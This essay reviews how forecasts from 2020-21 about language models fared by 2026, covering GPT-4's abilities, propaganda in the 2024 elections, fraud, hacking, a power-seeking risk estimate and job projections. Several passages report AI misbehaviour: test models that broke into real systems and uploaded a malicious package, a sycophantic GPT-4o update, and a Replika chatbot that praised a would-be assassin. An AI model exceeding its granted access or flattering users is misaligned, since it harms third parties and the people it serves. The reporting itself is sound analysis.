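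The chess question was harder than it looks because even a small error rate compounds over 1,000 moves. A version of GPT-2 trained on chess games had made illegal moves about 10% of the time. One commenter assumed that GPT-4 would be as much larger than GPT-3 as GPT-3 was than GPT-2, applied the scaling law for model size, and estimated that GPT-4's moves would be illegal 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 legal moves in a row is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Even a model whose moves are legal 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 legal moves in a row.

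The clearest miss was a commenter's prediction that GPT-4 would fail at least half the questions at the end of textbook chapters, even after reading the chapters, and would get only about 1% of those that require combining ideas. The commenter's examples came from a book for ten-year-olds and included whether you would weigh the same on the sun as on Earth. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with science questions up to university level. The textbook's questions weren't multiple choice, but that difference can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

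Whether the prediction about taxes held up depends on how much of the job counts. At GPT-4's launch, OpenAI showed it working out an invented couple's standard deduction from the text of the tax code, which is much less than completing a return. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in the forms. One commenter had offered a one-dollar bet at even odds that GPT-7 would manage the multiplication.

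### Four hundred trillion parameters

The remark about GPT-7 came from an attempt to calculate how big a model would have to be to multiply long numbers. Doubt was reasonable at the time. Mind Matters (2020) quotes the programmer Kevin Lacker as saying he knew of no neural network that had learned basic arithmetic on many-digit numbers from data.

The LessWrong calculation extrapolated from two models in the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on two-digit multiplication was about 10% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 30% for the one with 175 billion, and the commenter assumed that each further increase in size of about 13.5 times would triple accuracy again. The commenter used GPT-3's subtraction results to estimate how much accuracy would fall with longer numbers. GPT-3 was nearly perfect at subtraction with two digits and right about 10% of the time with five, so the commenter assumed that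 a model nearly perfect at two-digit multiplication would also get about 10% with five digits.

| Parameters | Two-digit multiplication | Five-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 10% | |
| 175 billion | 30% | |
| 2.4 trillion | 90% | about 10% |
| 32 trillion | | 30% |
| 430 trillion | | 90% |

The last row is 175 billion × 13.5³, which the commenter rounded to 400 trillion. Under DeepMind's later scaling rule, such a model would need about nine quadrillion tokens of training text.

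The tripling rule rests on a single pair of models, and another reasonable rule fits their two scores just as perfectly but gives a very different answer. Multiplying two-digit numbers on paper takes four one-digit products, and multiplying five-digit numbers takes 25. If a model gets the answer right only when it gets every product right, scores of 10% and 30% imply success rates of 56% and 74% on each product, so the enlargement cut the error per product by about 40%. A score of 90% with five digits requires 99.6% on each product. At the same rate of improvement, that takes eight more enlargements and about 2 × 10²⁰ parameters, nearly half a million times the commenter's figure.

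Neither was a useful guide, because both assumed that only the model's size would change and that it had to give the whole product at once. Reasoning models write out the multiplication in small, easy steps, so they don't need to be much larger to multiply longer numbers. Since 2023, OpenAI has also let its models run code, which gives an exact answer.

The discussion gave better reasons to expect progress than the calculation did. The commenter had stated the assumption and suggested that a change in architecture, or in how the model splits up text, might overturn the result. Another user showed how irregular the splitting was by noting that GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for 819 of the numbers up to 1,000 but for only 912 of those up to 200,000. Someone else pointed out that a program can generate unlimited correct multiplications to train on.

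### When GPT-4 would arrive, and how big it would be

The Metaculus crowd had expected GPT-4 to be released in August 2022, nearly seven months too early. OpenAI finished training the model that same month, according to *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*. The crowd was therefore almost exactly right about when the model would exist, perhaps by luck, but wrong about how long OpenAI would hold it back. By February 2023, a month before the release, the crowd's median had moved to May, which was two months too late.

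Forecasts of GPT-4's size were wrong in both directions. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied it, but the number was still spreading on social media in early 2023, usually as a huge circle next to a small dot for GPT-3. Simple arithmetic gave reason to doubt it. Training a model of that size on only the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 saw would take 6 × 100 trillion × 300 billion, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and the model would still have far too little data for its size. Training it on as much data as DeepMind's recipe calls for would have taken more than 50,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI has never published the real parameter count. Unofficial reports put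 it at around 1.8 trillion, which would make the rumoured figure more than fifty times too high.

The forecasts reviewed in the *Retrospective* made the opposite mistake. They date from February 2023, so they serve only as a comparison. But they drew mostly on data from 2020 and 2021, and the forecaster thought they could have been made two years earlier with little loss of accuracy.

| Property of GPT-4 | Forecast | Outcome |
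|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | about 2.2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Parameters | 175 billion | undisclosed |
| Accepts | text | text and images |
| Longest context (tokens) | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| MMLU score | 79.4% | 86.4% |

The forecaster assumed that OpenAI would make no important advance in algorithms, and later called this assumption the forecast's biggest weakness. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would make 50% more mistakes on MMLU than it did. Steinhardt's July 2022 prediction of 82% was closer.

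### What the doubters got right

In June 2022, Marcus made a testable version of the sceptics' case in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He conceded that newer models fix individual examples, but offered to bet that he and Davis, given free access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He also said it would be very surprising if GPT-4 were reliable. It proved unreliable within days of its release, when users found that it misidentified the third word of a sentence and that it gave up on an integral when its first methods failed, instead of looking for another. The prediction deserves only modest credit, because many optimists also expected GPT-4 to make mistakes. They disagreed with Marcus about whether a bigger model would make far fewer of them, and GPT-4 did make far fewer.

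*gpt-4 prediction*, a post Nostalgebraist wrote in late 2022, made a riskier claim, that businesses would use GPT-4 for the same narrow jobs as GPT-3, and in roughly the same amounts, for at least a year after its release. The post proposed OpenAI's revenue as a test, because the company expected rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 and the two forecasts were unlikely to both come true. OpenAI had reportedly projected $1 billion for 2024 and took in about $3.7 billion. Nostalgebraist had argued that people didn't know how to use these models and that a chat interface only hid the problem, but customers turned out to be willing to find uses for themselves.

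The sceptics' warning about invented facts has held up longest. Marcus and Davis quoted Douglas Summers-Stay, the colleague who ran their tests, comparing GPT-3 to an improvising actor who "will just fake it" when stuck for an answer. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Later models invent facts less often, but all still do it. Larger models contain more facts and so have fewer gaps to fill, but most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards developers for building models that guess.

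## 2024: predicted propaganda, misuse and other harms

The risk forecasts of 2020 and 2021 were mostly about deliberate deception, especially propaganda, rather than unintentional errors like the court cases that ChatGPT invented and New York lawyers cited. Their first big test came in 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections.

### What the warnings said

OpenAI gave only a mild warning about misuse in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and made-up stories to gain a victim's trust as possible misuses. They had monitored forums where less skilled criminals discuss their methods and had found no successful use of language models since GPT-2, so they called the threat from that group "not immediate". Professional analysts had also seen no change in how state-backed groups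 operated.

Brown and colleagues thought language models' unreliability was limiting their misuse. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone still has to check every message. They expected later models to be consistent enough to attract more interest from malicious actors, but didn't say when.

Four months later, McGuffie and Newhouse were more alarmed in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020). Their terrorism research centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of training to make GPT-2 imitate the manifestos of mass shooters, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few examples. When they asked whether QAnon, the anonymous source of an American conspiracy theory, was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence. After they put three conspiratorial questions and answers in the prompt, it answered yes. They thought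 OpenAI's safeguards were strong, but that copies without safeguards posed a significant risk of "large-scale online radicalization and recruitment" and that successful weaponization of them was "likely".

It therefore mattered how soon others could build such a model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* records a suggestion that developers might have a lead of only six to nine months. Huawei announced a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, so the estimate was slightly too short. No model of GPT-3's size was free to download until BLOOM, 26 months after GPT-3. But extremists didn't need one that large. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a downloadable model with 6 billion parameters on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and had it post about 30,000 messages there. McGuffie and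 Newhouse were right about how little effort this would take, but there is still no good evidence that machine-written posts have recruited extremists on a large scale.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) were as concerned about readers as about propagandists. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, and argued that people would mistake its fluent text for the words of someone accountable. They expected machine-written term papers, social media bots and extremist forums full of imaginary supporters. They also warned that applications built to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". That warning is too broad to score, but it pointed to harms that most of the propaganda forecasts ignored.

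### Georgetown's experiments

The most careful forecast about propaganda was *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in May 2021. Its researchers tested GPT-3 on six tasks that a disinformation campaign needs. It excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and easily imitated QAnon's style. With a person choosing and editing its output, it could write credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups within minutes.

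Longer pieces needed more supervision. One news article called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump", according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021). After the team corrected such mistakes, most of their colleagues found it hard to tell whether a person or a machine had written the article.

For the sixth job, persuasion, survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, and the share opposing American sanctions on China doubled. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, adds that readers found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time. Dunhill gives the sample as 1,171 people, but Infosecurity Magazine (2021) gives it as around 1,700, and Breaking Defense reports a 50% rise in opposition to sanctions instead of a doubling.

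Even the largest figure reflects only what people thought just after reading. Micah Musser, one of the researchers, told an audience that nobody knew how long the effect lasted or whether propagandists were already using such models.

CSET wrote of the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of a flood of automated propaganda, and added that hostile governments could afford the technology but might not choose to use it. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes its conclusion that no existing system "could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Andrew Lohn, another of the researchers, said that August that a campaign also needs a huge number of fake accounts to spread its messages, which a language model doesn't supply. He said defenders had little hope of recognising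 the text and advised them to look for the accounts instead.

Some observers thought even this went too far. The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) argued that people could invent lies more cheaply than GPT-3 could, and that GPT-3 was useless to troll farms. Participants in the OpenAI and Stanford workshop had also disagreed about cost, and agreed only that someone should measure it.

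### Can persuade, will be used, will change minds

People discussing these forecasts often treated three claims as one: that models can write persuasive propaganda, that propagandists will use them, and that public opinion will shift as a result. An experiment can settle whether a model's propaganda persuades its readers. Whether propagandists use models depends on their own choices, and a shift in public opinion also requires that enough people read the propaganda and keep believing it.

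GPT-3 could already persuade people. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an experiment that compared GPT-3's articles with six pieces of real propaganda from covert foreign campaigns. In the published results, 24% of people who had read neither agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions and 47% of those who read the originals. Later models are far more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

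OpenAI's reports are enough to show that troll farms did find language models useful by 2024. In May of that year the company said it had stopped five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models to write comments, translate articles and fix code. None scored above two on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. OpenAI can see only its own service, so its reports leave out anyone running a downloaded model, and it has an interest in showing that it keeps misuse under control.

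The evidence for a shift in opinion is much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Models are most persuasive when people deliberately discuss the issue with them, and voters rarely have such discussions with troll farms.

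A message's effect on an election can be much smaller than its effect on the people who read it. Suppose a message reaches 5% of voters, changes the minds of a tenth of them, and a quarter of those still hold the new opinion on election day. It has then changed the opinion of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.25 of the electorate, or one voter in 800. A model that writes twice as persuasively would raise this to one in 400, but it wouldn't help the message reach more people. The Georgetown survey measured only the share of readers whose minds were changed.

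### The elections of 2024

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined all 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, their analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that half weren't deceptive. For the 39 that were, they estimated the cost of getting a similar result from an actor or a video editor, which according to Reason was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. Lowering the cost of production makes little difference if it was already low, so both sides in the workshop's argument about cost probably gave it too much weight.

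The best-known American case was a January 2024 phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated it. Fear of punishment also seems to have shaped the use of AI elsewhere. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in India and Taiwan, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to limit the legal and reputational risk. AI didn't drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the US campaign's last weeks, which were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

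Other assessments also found little effect. *Evaluating the Propensity of Generative AI for Producing Harmful Disinformation* (2024) tested models just before the American election, and its later revision acknowledges evidence that AI-assisted influence operations had only a limited impact on the election. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results in general.

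The 78 cases are weaker evidence about GPT-3's successors than they look, because a database of known cases mostly records fake pictures, voices and videos, while the forecasts of 2020 and 2021 were about text. If a troll farm had used a model to write ten thousand ordinary-looking comments, *Wired* would probably never have heard of it. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would cause no misinformation apocalypse, so they were partly assessing their own prediction. Meta's figures help a little, because the company sees far more than journalists do. It reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections, though that figure depends on the fact-checkers having recognised AI content.

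Georgetown's forecast did well on this evidence. The technology worked, governments tried it, and distribution remained the bottleneck. But the researchers gave no probability for the flood of propaganda they called plausible, so the forecast would have looked nearly as good if the flood had come.

### The divided internet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a bolder forecast in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's future published in August 2021. In the story, AI propaganda multiplies from 2024, partisan models keep their users in echo chambers, and AI makes censorship much easier. By 2026, American liberals and conservatives use separate sets of online services.

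Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, "I think I basically missed this." People did sort themselves politically to some extent when some users left Twitter for Bluesky after Elon Musk bought it. But AI had little to do with that, and the separation was far less extensive than in the story.

Kokotajlo used to explain the miss by saying that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower than feared to misuse the technology, but is no longer sure that this is true. Another explanation is that the politics of technology companies changed. In 2021, many of them seemed to Kokotajlo to be moderating discussion in favour of the left. Kokotajlo expected them to continue, with better tools, until conservatives quit and built their own services. Instead, the companies did less of this, and some came to support Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had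 treated their attitude in one year as permanent, the same error Branwen made about the AI laboratories.

Collier suggested a technical reason, which is that developers have found it hard to give a model a political slant that differs from its training data. xAI has had only limited success with Grok. Kokotajlo replied that a competent manipulator would give the model a slant too slight for anyone to notice. This would be difficult, because the developer would have to measure whether users were changing their minds and train on that signal. Kokotajlo doubts that any company is doing this.

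Kokotajlo still has "huge error bars" on the amount of covert influence, and thinks it could be as large as the story predicted without anyone realising. No evidence could fully rule that out, but the covert chatbot experiment tested something close to the slight tilt and measured an effect of one percentage point. An effect of that size would be useful to a company that could apply it to every user before a close election, but it would not split a country's internet in two. The separate services would have been impossible to miss, so that part of the forecast failed.

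### Fraud, hacking and a list of 21 risks

In December 2021, DeepMind published the most complete list of harms from the period, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). It describes 21 risks and labels each "observed" or "anticipated". The table tracks five of them.

| Risk | Label in 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False medical or legal advice | Observed | Less frequent per answer, but far more people ask |
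| Personalised scams | Anticipated | Happening |
| Help with cyberattacks | Anticipated | Happening, including espionage by states |
| Surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Attempted, on the evidence of accounts that OpenAI has banned |
| Unsafe trust in chatbots that seem human | Anticipated | Happening, with several deaths before the courts |

That looks like a very good record, but the list gave no probabilities, dates or order of importance. Harms labelled "anticipated" came with a note that their likelihood should be investigated. Such a list can fail only by omitting something, which becomes less likely as the list gets longer. It is more useful to examine the mechanisms and the limits that Weidinger and colleagues set.

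Weidinger and colleagues were right about how language models would help with fraud. Sending a million emails was already cheap, they noted, so a model would help mainly by tailoring each message and keeping up the conversation. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on the link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written. Emails from human experts did equally well, while the rate for ordinary junk mail was 12%. In a notorious fraud that year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues. Weidinger and colleagues' list did not cover this kind of fraud because it left out systems that combine language with images or sound.

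Weidinger and colleagues were right about the direction of AI-assisted hacking but underestimated its scale. They thought that future coding tools might write simple working programs with less and less human help, and that criminals could use them to make malicious software. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Weidinger and colleagues had deliberately excluded capabilities they thought were several years away, and this one took just under four years to appear.

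Cheating on essays was the easiest misuse to predict. Brown et al., Bender et al. and Weidinger et al. all mentioned it briefly, and it became one of the most common. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, 88% of undergraduates said they had used AI for assessed work, and 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into it.

### Harms that got little attention

On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old carrying a crossbow broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle to kill the Queen. He had told his companion on Replika, a chatbot app, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. McGuffie and Newhouse had imagined recruits surrounded by fake extremists. This chatbot had no ideology and encouraged him because it tended to agree with its user.

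Weidinger and colleagues came closest to foreseeing emotional dependence on chatbots. In their invented example, an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. They also mentioned "addictive applications" in passing, but their main concern in that part of the list was that trusting users would give away private information. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, each about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people in that state would look for someone to talk to anyway. By then, several families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers.

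Flattery got even less attention. Weidinger and colleagues mention a "yea-sayer" effect, but only for chatbots that go along with a user's stereotypes. The best forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, who in September 2021 described models that would turn into "sycophants" because people reward answers they like. If people rate agreement more highly than correction, training on those ratings teaches the model to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it praised almost anything users told it. The company had given users' thumbs-up ratings a bigger part in training. Brown and colleagues had recommended learning from people but hadn't discussed this side effect.

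The misuse forecasts also assumed that any attacker would be a person. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

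For years before GPT-3, writers on AI safety had discussed systems that pursue a goal regardless of side effects. Weidinger and colleagues left such risks to that literature. It was mostly concerned with far more powerful systems, and few people in either group were thinking about a badly configured test in 2026.

### Why a 5% chance of catastrophe has no score yet

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the most detailed estimate for those powerful systems in April 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes at about 5% by 2070. He calculated this by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each estimated as if the earlier steps had happened.

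| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans strategically becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

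The deadline is 44 years away, and the years so far provide little evidence about the forecast. If Carlsmith and an imaginary pessimist who put the chance at 50% both spread the risk evenly over the period, Carlsmith would have given humanity a 99.4% chance of reaching December 2026 without a catastrophe, and the pessimist 92.4%. That outcome is only 1.08 times as likely under Carlsmith's forecast as under the pessimist's. If both expected most of the danger to come later, as seems likely, the ratio is even closer to one. There is also a selection problem, because a catastrophe of this kind might leave nobody to score the forecast.

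Even in 2070, a single outcome will barely distinguish between moderate forecasts. If the predicted event hasn't happened, a 5% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0025 and a 10% forecast will get 0.01, and there will be no comparable events to include in an average.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. A revision doesn't prove the first figure wrong, and part of such an increase can come from the least alarming steps in the table. If the first two steps become certain, the product rises from 5.1% to 9.9% without any new evidence about whether the systems will be safe.

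In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith described another forecasting mistake. Someone who expects to become more worried after encountering a very capable model should already be more worried, because a consistent forecaster can't know in advance which way the next revision will go. If people's estimates rise after every impressive release, they were probably underreacting before, or are now responding more to the experience than to the evidence.

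The separate steps are easier to test than Carlsmith's combined estimate. Events since 2021 have made the first two look more likely than he assumed. The break-ins of 2026 are slightly relevant to the fourth, since the models gained access that nobody had meant to give them. But they did so to finish a task their testers had set, and Anthropic found no sign of any other purpose.

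## 2025: predicted effects on jobs and work

Most predictions about jobs had deadlines of five or ten years, whereas Carlsmith's forecast has decades left to run. The World Economic Forum made a forecast for 2025, and Sam Altman made one for March 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics made a set for 2030, and the first half of that forecast period can now be checked.

### 85 million jobs lost, 97 million gained

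In October 2020 the World Economic Forum estimated that by 2025 a new division of labour between people and machines might displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million, across 15 industries and 26 economies. The numbers came from a survey of executives, mostly heads of personnel, representing nearly 300 companies with 8 million workers. Of these companies, 43% expected technology to shrink their workforce and 34% expected it to grow (World Economic Forum, 2020).

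In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), companies expected increasingly redundant roles to fall from 15.4% to 9% of their staff and emerging roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. The fall (6.4 points) is larger than the rise (5.7 points), yet the headline forecast was a net gain of 12 million jobs. That forecast works out to about 13 million jobs lost per point of decline and about 17 million created per point of growth. If growth were converted at the same rate as decline, there would be 76 million new jobs and a net loss of 9 million. The forecast is optimistic rather than pessimistic only because the rates differ, though the Forum may have had a good reason for the difference, such as how it weighted countries and industries.

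Nobody can check the two totals, because no statistical office counts jobs lost to a new division of labour. The employers' guesses had also changed greatly in two years. The NZ Herald pointed out that the Forum had earlier predicted 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created, a net gain nearly five times as large.

Employers surveyed for the same report also estimated that machines did about a third of the work in 2020 and expected that share to reach 47% by 2025. In the Forum's 2023 edition, employers put the share at 34%, a rise of one percentage point in three years, compared with the 14 points expected over five.

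### Legal documents, medical advice and code

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots were doing both by 2023. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

The forecast was right, but it didn't specify how good the advice had to be. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than a group left to use whatever they normally would. The participants often left out details or didn't pick up the right suggestion. Those models dated from 2024 and newer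 ones ask better questions, but the experiment shows why a program that can do part of a doctor's job may still fail to do it when patients use it.

Predictions about programming were bolder. In July 2020 a demonstration of GPT-3 turning plain English into code for a web page spread widely, and the essay *Will GPT-3 Kill Coding?* said that machines would soon dominate programming. People made similar claims again in June 2021, when GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company, released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In GitHub's own test, Copilot filled in missing Python functions correctly on the first try 43% of the time.

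Few of these claims had a date, and they conflated machines writing most code with programmers losing their jobs. Machines now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, as the enthusiasts expected. That doesn't necessarily put programmers out of work, as OpenAI's researchers explained in their 2021 paper on Codex, the model behind Copilot. Engineers also confer with colleagues, write specifications and maintain old systems. If an engineer spends 30% of the day writing code and a machine takes over all of it without taking up any of the engineer's time, the engineer can get at most 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, times as much done, unless the machine does some of the other work too.

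### The official projections, occupation by occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its projections for 2020 to 2030 in September 2021. Its economists start with population and the labour force, work out total demand, divide that among industries and then estimate which occupations each industry will need. They adjust the occupation estimates for technology they can already see in use. The bureau projects figures only for 2030, so the table assumes a straight-line change from 2020 and compares the resulting estimate with the latest count. The figures include the self-employed.

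| Occupation | Jobs in 2020 | Projected change to 2030 | Projected path, 2025 | Actual, 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 186,000 | −10% | 178,000 (2024) | 121,200 (2024) | −32% |
| Software developers and testers | 1,848,000 | +22% | 2,053,000 | 1,905,400 | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 81,000 | +24% | 91,000 | 73,900 | −19% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,923,000 | −1% | 2,907,000 | 2,666,000 | −8% |
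| Writers and authors | 143,000 | +9% | 150,000 | 140,300 | −6% |
| All occupations | 153.5 million | +8% | 159.5 million | 170.3 million | +7% |

All five occupations fell short, and a weak labour market can't explain it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2020–30 overview projected 11.9 million new jobs in ten years. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) puts total employment in 2025 at 170.3 million, nearly 17 million more than five years earlier.

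Of the forecasts that got the direction wrong, the one for translators was furthest off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected their number to grow by about 2.2% a year, but it fell by about 1.9% a year. Most of the recent loss seems to have been among freelancers. Slator, a trade publication, reports 78,300 jobs for 2023, of which 32% were self-employed. The Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025, with 28% self-employed. These figures imply that the number of freelancers fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. The estimates are rough because the shares are rounded and the survey of the self-employed is small, but it makes sense that agencies would cut freelance orders first. The category also includes court, hospital and sign-language interpreters, whose work is harder to replace, so the fall among people who translate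 documents was probably steeper than the overall fall.

The Bureau correctly predicted that programmer jobs would decline, but it greatly underestimated the decline. The occupation covers people who turn a developer's design into code, and it was shrinking long before GPT-3. FRED's *Employed full time*, a household survey series, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007. Employers also gave many programmers a different title. CodeGuru's *Occupational Outlook for Programmers and Developers* advised readers at the time to call themselves developers, since developers earned over $20,000 more. Counting programmers, developers and testers together removes most of the effect of these title changes. Together they held about 2.03 million jobs in 2020 and about 2 million in 2025. Neither the predicted replacement of programmers nor the growth of nearly a fifth that the Bureau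 projected for the decade had happened by then.

Customer service employment reversed more clearly. It rose to about 2.98 million in 2022, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* then projected a 5% decline to 2.82 million by 2032. Employment had already fallen below that level by 2025. The figure for writers was close to the projection and is the weakest evidence in the table, because a 6% gap in such a small occupation is within the range of ordinary revisions.

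### Allowing for the pandemic and interest rates

The projections started from 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment to grow 7.7 percent from 2020 to 2030* (2021), projected growth for all occupations falls to 1.7% when the recovery of lost jobs is excluded. The number of cooks employed in 2025 may therefore be no guide to the long-run trend. But the Bureau also noted that computer occupations as a group had lost no jobs in the pandemic, so they had no losses to recover. The pandemic instead inflated their employment, because companies moved online and hired developers faster than they could sustain.

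Whether the forecast for developers looks too low or too high depends on its starting year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers and software quality assurance analysts and testers* projected 1,785,200 jobs for 2029 in the edition that began in 2019, or 1,851,200 if the pandemic strongly changed habits. The edition that began in 2020 projected 2,257,400 for 2030. Much of that increase probably came from a change in how the Bureau counted. By 2025, the number of developers had already passed the earlier edition's projection for 2029, so that forecast was too low.

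Higher interest rates also make it hard to tell whether AI caused a drop in developers' employment after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in March 2022 to over 5% by the middle of 2023. Technology companies that had borrowed and hired freely began cutting staff, and advertisements for software jobs were already falling when ChatGPT was released.

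Researchers can separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates by comparing workers in the same company in the same month. A rise in interest rates affects the whole company. If employment falls among its junior programmers but not its maintenance staff, interest rates alone are a poor explanation, although they may affect some of the company's projects more than others. The national counts in the table don't allow this comparison, so they can show that the projections were wrong but not how much of the error was due to AI.

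### What models can do and what firms use

Forecasters in 2020 and 2021 often predicted unemployment from a demonstration alone. For a model to cause unemployment, firms have to adopt it, their workers have to produce more with it, and demand for the product must not grow so much that the firms still need all their workers.

The first link is now strong. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compare a model's work with an experienced person's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model won or tied 48% of the comparisons, and by December a newer one had reached 71%. These tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. In the Remote Labor Index, published that October, agents attempted 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans, and the best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of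 them. Models have advanced a great deal since, but the difference between the two results shows how much a forecast depends on whether "the job" means a task or a whole project.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) rank occupations by how far AI overlaps with them, but don't predict which will shrink. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the top category, including web developers and customer service representatives. Three of the five datasets behind the categories estimate what AI could do, and two record what people ask Claude and Microsoft's Copilot assistant to do.

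*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives may not know how their staff use chatbots, and they are poor judges of small changes, so the survey is stronger evidence against a large effect at most firms than against a modest one.

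### More code, and how much more software?

The best early evidence on output comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents at a software company that introduced a GPT-based assistant in stages. The rollout began in late 2020, when people were still arguing about whether GPT-3 had any practical use. The assistant read customers' messages and suggested replies. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about twice as large for beginners, while the most experienced agents gained little.

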